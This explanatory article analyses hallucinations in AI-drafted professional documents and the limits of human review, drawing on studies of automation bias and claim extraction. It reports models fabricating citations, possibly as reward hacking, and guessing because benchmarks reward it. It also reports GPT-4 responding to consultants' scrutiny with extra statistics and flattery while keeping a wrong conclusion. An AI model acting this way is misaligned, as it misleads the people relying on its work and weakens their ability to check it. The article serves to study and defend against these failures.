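# Factual, citation and reasoning hallucinations in AI-written professional documents, and how to check for them

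## The three kinds of error and how a language model produces them

Lawyers, consultants, doctors and researchers use generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft court filings, consulting reports, clinical notes and other documents that people rely on because of who issued them. Each system runs on a large language model, a program that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, which words tend to follow others. Most of what it writes is fluent and much of it is right, but some is false or unsupported and reads like the rest. Such output is usually called hallucination.

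*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. People working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the input document did not support, even if the passage was true. With large language models, it came to mean almost any fluent falsehood. This meaning is too broad for someone checking a document, because invented figures, bad references and arithmetic errors require different checks.

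The passage below, made up for illustration, might come from a consultant's report to a group of hospitals.

> "Regional hospitals cut 30-day readmissions from 18.0% to 15.3% after adopting early-discharge planning (Hartley and Moss 2023). This 15% reduction, applied to the client's 12,000 discharges a year, would avoid 1,800 readmissions and save £5.4 million at £3,000 each."

The reference to Hartley and Moss is invented. The £3,000 figure does not come from any accounts, tariff or study. The inference is also wrong, because 15% is the relative fall in readmissions but the passage applies it to all discharges.

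The £3,000 is a factual fabrication, meaning a false statement about the world, such as an invented figure, event, name or quotation. It counts as one whether or not a source is cited.

A citation hallucination is an error in the link between a claim and its source. The citation may be invented, like Hartley and Moss, which matches no real source, or it may be unsupported, meaning that the source is real but does not support the claim.

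The 1,800 figure comes from a reasoning failure, which is a faulty step between evidence and conclusion. The fault may be a wrong calculation, rule or inference, or a missing premise. This failure is silent, meaning that nothing in the output indicates it.

Each kind of error can occur without the others. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, opens a discussion of AI falsehoods with a case from February 2025. Google's AI Overview, which puts a generated summary into search results, presented an April Fool's satire about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. The source existed and contained the claim, but the claim was false. A document can also cite an invented reference for a true statement, or reach the right number through a faulty calculation.

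More often, the errors occur together. Without Hartley and Moss, the 18.0% and 15.3% figures have no support, so the savings estimate would be unsupported even if its arithmetic were correct. The kind of error can also depend on whether the document attributes a claim to a source or infers it. Suppose a real study reports only that hospitals with early-discharge planning had fewer readmissions. If a document cites the study for the claim that planning *caused* the reduction, it has an unsupported citation. If it reports the study correctly but then concludes that planning caused the reduction, it has a reasoning failure. A checker can find the first mistake by reading the study, but has to test the inference to find the second, because the citation is accurate.

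### How a model comes to write falsehoods

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Unless the developer has attached a search tool, this process doesn't include looking anything up. The model produces a citation such as "Hartley and Moss 2023" the same way it produces the words around it. In a consultant's writing, a bracket is likely to follow a claim about hospitals, and the bracket is likely to contain two surnames and a recent year.

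Developers first train the model to assign high probability to the text that really does come next in its training data, a stage known as pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that this stage creates pressure towards falsehood even if every sentence in the data is true. Their argument compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half random errors. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The proof then ties the two tasks together:

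error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of possible errors. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. A model that cannot tell true statements of some type from false ones will therefore also write false statements of that type.

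Pretrained models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, because both follow patterns, but facts such as a stranger's birthday do not. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The cost of a readmission at a particular hospital group is the same sort of fact, since it may appear in only one set of accounts or nowhere.

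The once-only argument predicts few errors in references, because a published paper is also listed on its author's web page, in a curriculum vitae, on publication servers and in other papers' reference lists. References have nonetheless been a prominent source of hallucinations, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their work. They suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less well than a database would. This is a conjecture, but their own example fits it. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a plausible but wrong answer. Models easily learn the form of a reference because it follows a pattern, but the link between a particular title, author and year is arbitrary.

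Some reasoning failures also come from a poor representation of the input. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as single letters. The error in the hospital passage is more ordinary. The passage correctly calculates 15% of 12,000 as 1,800, but the 15% should not have been applied to the client's discharges. The phrase "applied to the client's discharges" reads as naturally as the correct one. Once a wrong premise is in the text, every later token depends on it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes a tendency to "snowball", in which a model keeps the text coherent by continuing to elaborate a flawed premise.

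### Why further training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train the model again on human ratings and automatic scores, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after this post-training largely to how models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns a tenth of a point on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance, as it does for a student in an exam without penalties. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

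On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, ranking by accuracy alone puts OpenAI's o4-mini slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models with a simple safeguard, in which the model generates two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy,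 from 0.71 to 0.61 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer trying to rank highly on a leaderboard would drop it. When the question stated the rule, models using the safeguard scored higher at every penalty tested. The experiment shows that standard scoring penalizes a safeguard that reduces errors, but not that standard scoring caused the models to guess in the first place.

Human raters also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and automatic graders trained on their choices learn the same preference. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), when developers train a model on school maths problems and reward only a matching final number, refusals are never rewarded, so training favours giving a number whether or not it is correct.

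Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination is caused by a model's architecture rather than by incentives. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, must always produce a next token. On their account, it has no representation of what it knows, so it never chooses between answering and abstaining. They argue that better incentives would therefore change the style of the output without removing the cause of hallucination. As support, they describe their "Licensing Oracle", an external module that checks each claim against a structured database and forces an abstention when the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

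This goes too far in one respect, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens that a model can produce. The SimpleQA comparison shows that one model can produce it much more often than another and make fewer errors as a result. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn abstention as a pattern. Their stronger point is that learning this pattern still does not give the model a way to check its answers against the world. An external check works where a suitable database exists, but that does not prove that nothing else could reduce the errors.

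*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) sets out theorems under which any computable language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. The proof constructs a "truth" that repeatedly differs from the model's output. It also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" would count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues allow abstention and offer a trivial counterexample, a system that has a fixed list of answers and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The theorems don't establish how often errors will appear in a consulting report.

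The most direct test of the incentive account on citations is Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. Adding a request for citations to the same model's prompt sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models, but not in the three original models that had only been pretrained. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. A control prompt that asked for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

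But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, and that pattern did not appear. The rest of the results could be explained by the model simply doing what it was asked. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". Whatever the cause, telling a model to "add references" to a finished draft encourages it to invent them.

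### What retrieval and longer reasoning change

Retrieval means having a model search documents and use what it finds in its answer. Liu and colleagues describe it as changing the information available to the model, which explains why it helps a great deal when a document contains the answer and much less when the answer has to be worked out. A model given the right page can still misread it, or fail to resolve a conflict between two pages or between a page and its training. Retrieval would therefore probably replace some invented citations with citations to real sources that don't support the claim. It would do little for the hospital calculation, because a model that had found a genuine readmission study could still have taken 15% of the wrong total.

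Longer reasoning has had more mixed results. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which fixes some errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company as V3, spelled DEEPSEEK out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, reported significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, especially when reasoning. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, also found clearly lower hallucination rates in reasoning models. However, more reasoning effort within the same model did not consistently lower the rate, partly because the answers grew longer and contained more claims and references that could be wrong.

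*PhantomBench* (2026) reports the reverse, with reasoning models hallucinating more than other models on questions where they had no knowledge to draw on. The amount of reasoning did not explain this, since the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B did better at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), attributes part of the disagreement between these findings to training. Pipelines that combine worked examples with reinforcement learning (training by reward) seem to reduce hallucination, while those that use only one tend to increase it.

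Whether extended thinking reduces errors also depends on the task. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models in small artificial worlds where the software records every fact. With extended thinking switched on, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of misreading its surroundings fell from 3.7% to 1.7%, but its rate of errors about what would cause what rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The suggested explanation is that careful rereading settles a question whose answer is in the supplied text, while a forecast, such as a savings estimate for a client, gives the model more room to make up plausible intermediate states.

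Visible reasoning steps do not guarantee a correct conclusion either. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) examined the written reasoning of chemistry and general models and found that even the most faithful released model fabricated about one claim in seven. A version trained with rewards for grounded steps fabricated 4.3% of its claims.

### How research taxonomies divide the same errors

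Researchers mostly classify hallucinations in two ways. The first distinguishes factuality, which is whether the output agrees with the real world, from faithfulness, which is whether it agrees with the user's instructions and documents. The second distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the supplied source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. The terms in the second classification have shifted in meaning. In work on summaries, an extrinsic statement could be true, but Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality.

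| Kind of error | Relation that fails | Factuality or faithfulness | Intrinsic or extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Statement to world | Factuality | Usually extrinsic; intrinsic if it contradicts a supplied document |
| Invented citation | Claim to source | Factuality | Extrinsic |
| Unsupported citation | Claim to source | Faithfulness if the user supplied the source; factuality if the model wrote from memory | Intrinsic if the source contradicts the claim; extrinsic if it is silent |
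| Reasoning failure | Evidence to conclusion | Either, or a class of its own, depending on the author | Intrinsic, for authors who place internal contradictions there |

The last row is untidy because researchers classify reasoning errors differently. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, a hallucination detector built on a list of eleven error types, put "flawed reasoning" and self-contradiction under faithfulness, but put errors in the order of cause and effect under factuality. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) makes logical fallacies a third main category.

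Liu and colleagues argue that every judgement of hallucination assumes a reference that fixes what is true, the part of that reference available to the model, and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Suppose a user gives a model a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. If the model replies that he is fictional and has no address, a researcher who studies summaries would call that a hallucination, while one who studies general questions would call it correct. It helps a checker to ask what a given sentence has to agree with, which may be the world, a cited page or the figures two lines above.

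### Disputes over "hallucination" and "confabulation"

Whether a reasoning failure counts as a hallucination depends on which of these references a researcher accepts. *HalluGuard* (2026) counts it as one, and divides hallucinations into "data-driven" and "reasoning-driven". It attributes 1,946 of 1,985 wrong answers to reasoning on a set of competition maths problems, and 88.9% on a broader set of written instructions. Kalai and colleagues also treat the miscounted Ds as a hallucination. One argument for this broad use is that a confident wrong inference does the same harm as a confident wrong fact and gives the reader as little warning.

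Those counts can also support a narrower definition, because if nearly every wrong answer in mathematics is a hallucination, the word has become a synonym for error. Liu and colleagues want to keep it for output that implies a false picture of the world. Under that definition, a poor plan based on a correct picture is a different kind of failure, and so is a confident tone rewarded in training. Kim and colleagues complain that papers apply the term to factual errors, reasoning inconsistencies and uncertain answers, often without defining it. They read the papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

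The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the claim that the client would avoid 1,800 readmissions could still count as a hallucination, because it is false by the passage's own figures. Their definition misses a bad step that happens to reach a true conclusion, and a bad recommendation drawn from true premises. Both matter in professional work, which is a good reason to prefer the broad sense, meaning output that is false or unsupported but presented as sound. Anyone buying a "hallucination detector" should ask which sense its makers meant, since a tool built to compare statements with sources may pass a document whose sums are wrong.

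The main alternative to the term "hallucination" is "confabulation", the clinical term for a false account that fills a gap in memory, without intent to deceive. "Confabulation" is clearly more accurate in one respect, because in medicine a hallucination is a perception of something absent, and a language model perceives nothing.

Kim and colleagues object that the clinical meaning of confabulation covers only missing or inaccessible knowledge. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Models make similar slips, which Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions. To distinguish these from confabulations, they ask the model the question in about ten equivalent ways. If the model answers any version correctly, they classify the error as a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt,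 they classify the error as a confabulation.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also uses "confabulation", but for arbitrary answers that disagree with one another when the user repeats the question. A model that gives the same wrong date every time is confabulating under the first definition but not the second. Both definitions come from work on questions with a short correct answer, and neither clearly covers a misread source or a misapplied percentage.

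Kim and colleagues report that about 40% of researchers in one survey chose the term "fabrication", which suits an invented figure but not a faulty inference. Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is too entrenched to replace. Checkers can keep using "hallucination" with little loss, as long as their note on each error also records whether it is an error of fact, citation or reasoning.

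## Why careful reading misses the errors

A partner at the consulting firm who read the hospital passage before it went to the client would find little to object to. The prose is clear, the readmission rates are given to one decimal place, the reference has two surnames and a year, and the passage includes the arithmetic behind the savings. Reviewers judge most work by signs like these because they don't have time to redo everything a colleague hands in.

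In human work, precise figures and polished writing are some evidence of careful research because they take effort to produce. A junior consultant who writes "15.3%" has normally copied it from a table, and one who skimped on the research has often skimped on the writing too. A language model can produce a well-formed reference without that effort, so the reference is very weak evidence that the paper exists.

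| Sign | What it usually means in human work | Kind of error that shows the same sign in AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The writer understood the subject well enough to explain it | All three |
| Specific detail | The writer looked up the figure, name or date | Factual fabrication |
| Correct format | The writer had the source at hand | Citation hallucination |
| Even confidence | The writer found no weak point that needed a hedge | All three |
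| Visible working | The writer went through the steps and could have noticed a mistake | Reasoning failure |

An invented source can closely resemble a real one. ChatGPT made up a case called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which a lawyer then cited in a US federal court. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that the fake case had a volume and page number in the Federal Reporter, a named appeals court and a holding on the point the lawyer needed.

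### What reading achieves in numbers

Reading can separate true claims from false ones only if the two look different. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the claims in a set of documents are false, and that 95% of the true claims and 85% of the false ones look fine to a careful reader. Out of 2,000 claims, 1,900 are true and 1,805 of those look fine. Of the 100 false claims, 85 look fine as well. The share of false claims among those that look fine is therefore

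85 / (1,805 + 85) ≈ 4.5%

The error rate was 5% before the reading. The reader marked 110 claims as doubtful, but 95 of those are true. The recall (the share of real errors that a check finds) is 15%, and the precision (the share of flagged items that are real errors) is about 14%.

The errors that readers miss add up over a whole document. If errors occur independently, a report with 40 claims has an 87% chance of containing at least one false claim. The chance is still 84% after a reader has decided that all 40 look fine.

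Reading more suspiciously may not help much. A more suspicious reader flags more false claims but also more true ones, and if both rise together, the claims they don't flag are hardly more reliable than before. Better models don't make reading more productive either. If only 1% of the claims were false, the same reader would flag 102 claims to find three errors.

### Readers who know they are looking for errors

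Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how well people find faults in reasoning when asked to look for them. They showed each of 800 online workers one moral situation, described in a picture and text, with a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict. Some of the reasoning was free of errors, and the rest contained an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail that the researchers had planted. Each worker said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. The researchers also gave the detection task to six AI models.

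| Reasoning chain | People who reported an error | Detection by the six models | People who missed the error and still gave agreement or trust of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% (false alarms) | – | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% | 13.0% |

These readers did far better than the imaginary one above, but they also raised more false alarms. If 5% of claims were false, about 2% of the claims that readers like these passed would still be false if the errors were invented details, and 3.6% if they were omissions. For every 100 invented details, they would catch 66 and wrongly flag about 295 true claims.

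Reviewing a real report is harder than the workers' task in some ways, since no one asks a partner about each paragraph of a forty-page report. It is easier in other ways, since the workers were not experts. Park and colleagues also chose moral questions as a worst case, because such questions have no agreed answer to look up.

Readers' trust in a chain of reasoning was much more closely related to how much they agreed with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82) than to the quality of the reasoning. People who missed an error trusted the flawed chain about as much as others trusted a clean one. Readers reported an error in only 40.5% of chains with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", compared with 50.4% of chains with hedged wording. They did not report trusting the confident versions more, so they may not have realized they were reading them less critically.

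Omissions are hard to spot because there is nothing on the page to notice. Rereading the hospital passage, for example, would not reveal that it never mentions whether the client's hospitals already plan discharges early. If they do, there may be little left to save. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to state, and so accept the argument without asking whether the step is true.

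Models have the same weakness. In five runs of the test on each item, a model identified contradictions every time but omissions in only 28.4% of runs. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

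*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the research. A lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a database, but nothing in a draft points to the controlling precedent that it leaves out. This is true for a reader who does not know the field, but a specialist may already know the missing precedent, and anyone with a list of what the document should contain can look for gaps. Specific questions also helped the models in Park and colleagues' study. The models detected 31% of omissions when asked a general question and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with false alarms on 20% of clean chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, they detected 90% but also flagged half of the clean chains.

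### Professionals who receive wrong advice

People who read an AI system's answer before settling on their own are also at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

The review's clearest example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All of them could see the mammogram, so access to the source did not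 prevent the bias.

Written advice from a language model can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations contained no errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. Some of that gap may reflect the lack of correct advice on those three cases rather than the influence of the errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the two.

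Shaw and Nave did include such a group. In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. Some worked alone, and the rest could consult a ChatGPT assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer, with a short rationale, to others. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, but did worse than people working alone when it was wrong, getting 31.5% right. People who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes the same pattern in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell below their baseline when the AI was wrong.

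Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence by 11.7 points, although about half of its answers were wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and could decline to answer for free. AI advice nearly doubled their confidence and made them less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong. Reviewers say "I don't know" by writing a query in the margin, so if the same effect holds in an office, they will query an AI-written draft less often than they should.

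Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. For each question, they recorded their own answer, saw a retrieval system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and then gave a final answer. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing its answers, physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

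The physicians who had answered correctly when the system was wrong are the closest match to a reviewer facing an unsupported citation. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so the questions where they saw support may have been harder. Still, the result suggests that glancing at the cited page is not a reliable safeguard, because a passage on the right topic can look like support for a claim it does not establish.

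### The consultants' experiment of 2023 and what followed

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) access to GPT-4. Those consultants worked faster and better than colleagues without it on tasks that suited the model, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer on a business problem chosen to be beyond its abilities. In BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (2023), Candelon, Krayer and colleagues observed that the model's persuasiveness made it hard to notice when a task did not suit it.

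The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). By then far stronger models had replaced GPT-4, so the 19-point figure is no guide to how often current models mislead consultants. A later study of BCG staff is more relevant to reviewing because it examined what happened when they challenged the model. The study involved 244 consultants, according to Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026). Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes the 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's output while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment.

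The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. Its replies to further questions contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Some replies prominently showed calculations, which sceptical reviewers look for as a sign of care. A follow-up question in the same chat therefore gives the reviewer more of the kind of text that misled them, and Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat.

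Explanations have also fallen short in medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

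### Time pressure and missing sources

Many reviewers have very little time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that public defenders in Utah have had as many as 525 misdemeanour cases each, and some in Louisiana as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each client. The patent attorney firm Marks & Clerk says the savings from legal AI often depend on skipping the slow human review that would make it safe.

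More time does not necessarily make people defer less to an AI assistant. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and others no limit. On puzzles where the assistant was wrong, its regular users were right 12.1% of the time with the limit and 20.4% without the limit. But when participants consulted the assistant and its advice was wrong, those with unlimited time followed it about as often (74.6%) as those with 30 seconds (72.3%). The puzzles needed only thought, whereas an office reviewer can also open the sources, which is a better use of extra time than rereading the draft.

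Reviewers short of time often check the first few pages and trust the rest. Restrepo and colleagues argue that this is dangerous because a run of correct output builds confidence just before a fabrication appears. Their evidence is a mathematical model of a single attention head, the component of a transformer that weighs earlier words when predicting the next one. With values they chose for illustration, its output switches from sound legal analysis to invented cases after six correct steps. A model this simple cannot predict where a real brief will go wrong. Even without it, checking only the opening is risky, because the opening usually restates agreed facts. The hard legal question comes later, where real authority is scarce and the lawyer most wants a supporting case.

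Marks & Clerk makes a similar point about confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits existing beliefs. A lawyer who asks for cases supporting an argument gets a list that appears to do so, and has little desire to find that one of the cases does not exist.

A reviewer without the source can judge only whether the text is plausible and self-consistent. The partner reading the hospital passage has neither the readmission study nor the client's accounts, so the invented £3,000 looks the same as a real figure would. People also defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Invented references have passed even peer review, where readers are expected to be sceptical. A tracker that Cheong and colleagues cite had recorded 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026, and the people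 involved included 16 judges.

### When reviewers do catch errors

Some reviewers do much better. *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write up medical consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who check such notes have usually just been in the room, so they can compare the notes with their own memory. Speech recognition also tends to garble words, which is easier to notice than fluent text that is made up. Omissions were again harder to find.

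Specialists can also find subtle errors in fluent prose. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), experts reviewing AI-drafted drug-development documents found an onset time of 11 hours that should have been 7, an increase where the data showed a decrease, and dose-response relationships that did not exist. They also noticed missing control-group results and dose regimens, because they knew what such a document has to contain. These findings do not show how many errors the experts missed.

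Narrow questions also help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule without a defence. Users checked one requirement at a time, such as the debtor's address or the date of the last payment. With the tool, they made 48% fewer errors on the address and 62% fewer on the balance owed, and took over 25% less time per requirement. Their precision generally rose, with no sign of a loss in recall. AI assistance therefore does not always make reviewers less attentive, and it seems to help most when it directs them to a specific question that the case documents can answer.

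Physicians can also respond sensibly to bad reasoning once they notice it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports 50 cases in which physicians rejected a model's reasoning as circular or hallucinated, and in 49 of them they also did not put its final answer first. But in the same study, physicians using a reasoning model without verifiable tools trusted an incorrect output in 67 cases and distrusted a correct one in 37. Both errors were less common with a model whose tool use they could inspect.

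Wrongly rejecting an AI's sound advice is called algorithm aversion, and Medical Economics reports that it is strongest among highly trained experts. It may partly explain why adding a doctor often fails to improve on the AI. If clinicians reliably kept the model's good answers and corrected its bad ones, the two together should beat the model alone. In the trials that *AI Consilium* summarizes, they did not consistently beat it.

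### What training, warnings and confidence displays add

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to measure its effect against. Professional experience reduced the radiologists' losses. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The physicians with the most to gain from AI may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

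Money and feedback together have a larger effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% for people who had neither. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and few workplaces could copy the method, because a consultant who approves a paragraph may not learn that it was wrong until months later, if at all.

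One trial of warnings and confidence displays had encouraging results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a general warning, and a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The trial tested the general warning and the case-by-case ratings only in combination, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

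The light is probably the more useful part, because it shows the physician which recommendation to doubt. The researchers based it on the average rating of three models from different families, so it gave physicians information they could not have got by reading the recommendation more carefully. However, the light will be green if all three models share a mistake.

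## Listing the claims in a document and the check each one needs

Reviewers do better with narrow questions than with a general instruction to look for errors, so a review can start by splitting the prose into a list of claims that can each pass or fail. The first sentence of the hospital passage needs more than one entry, because the study might exist but give different rates.

### Splitting sentences without changing what they claim

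*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for a list of the claims in a text. Each claim must follow from the text, each must keep its original meaning when read alone, and together they must cover everything verifiable in the text.

Items need not be as small as possible, because splitting has no natural end. The claim that California and New York banned plastic bags can be split into one claim for each state, but someone could go further and list "California exists" as a claim. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for fact-checking software, keeps "January 6, 2021" whole rather than splitting it into a claim about the day and a claim about the year. A workable rule is to stop splitting when one source or one calculation would settle the whole item. The two readmission rates can share an item because the same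 table in the study would settle both, but the 12,000 discharges and the £3,000 cost need separate items because they come from different records.

The person making the list should copy what the document claims, including its mistakes. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) prompts a model to do this even when a claim looks wrong, so that the check applies to the original claim and not to a silently corrected one. People make silent corrections too. A reviewer who knows that the 15% applies to readmissions may write that down, which leaves the document's error off the list.

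Each claim must keep the context needed to check it. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of splitting a sentence about Einstein and getting "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", where "He" should be replaced with his name. Other missing context is harder to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find that Smith opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was right. Their test is whether adding the missing context would change the verdict. Their tool, Claimify, puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so the checker can see which words were not in the original sentence.

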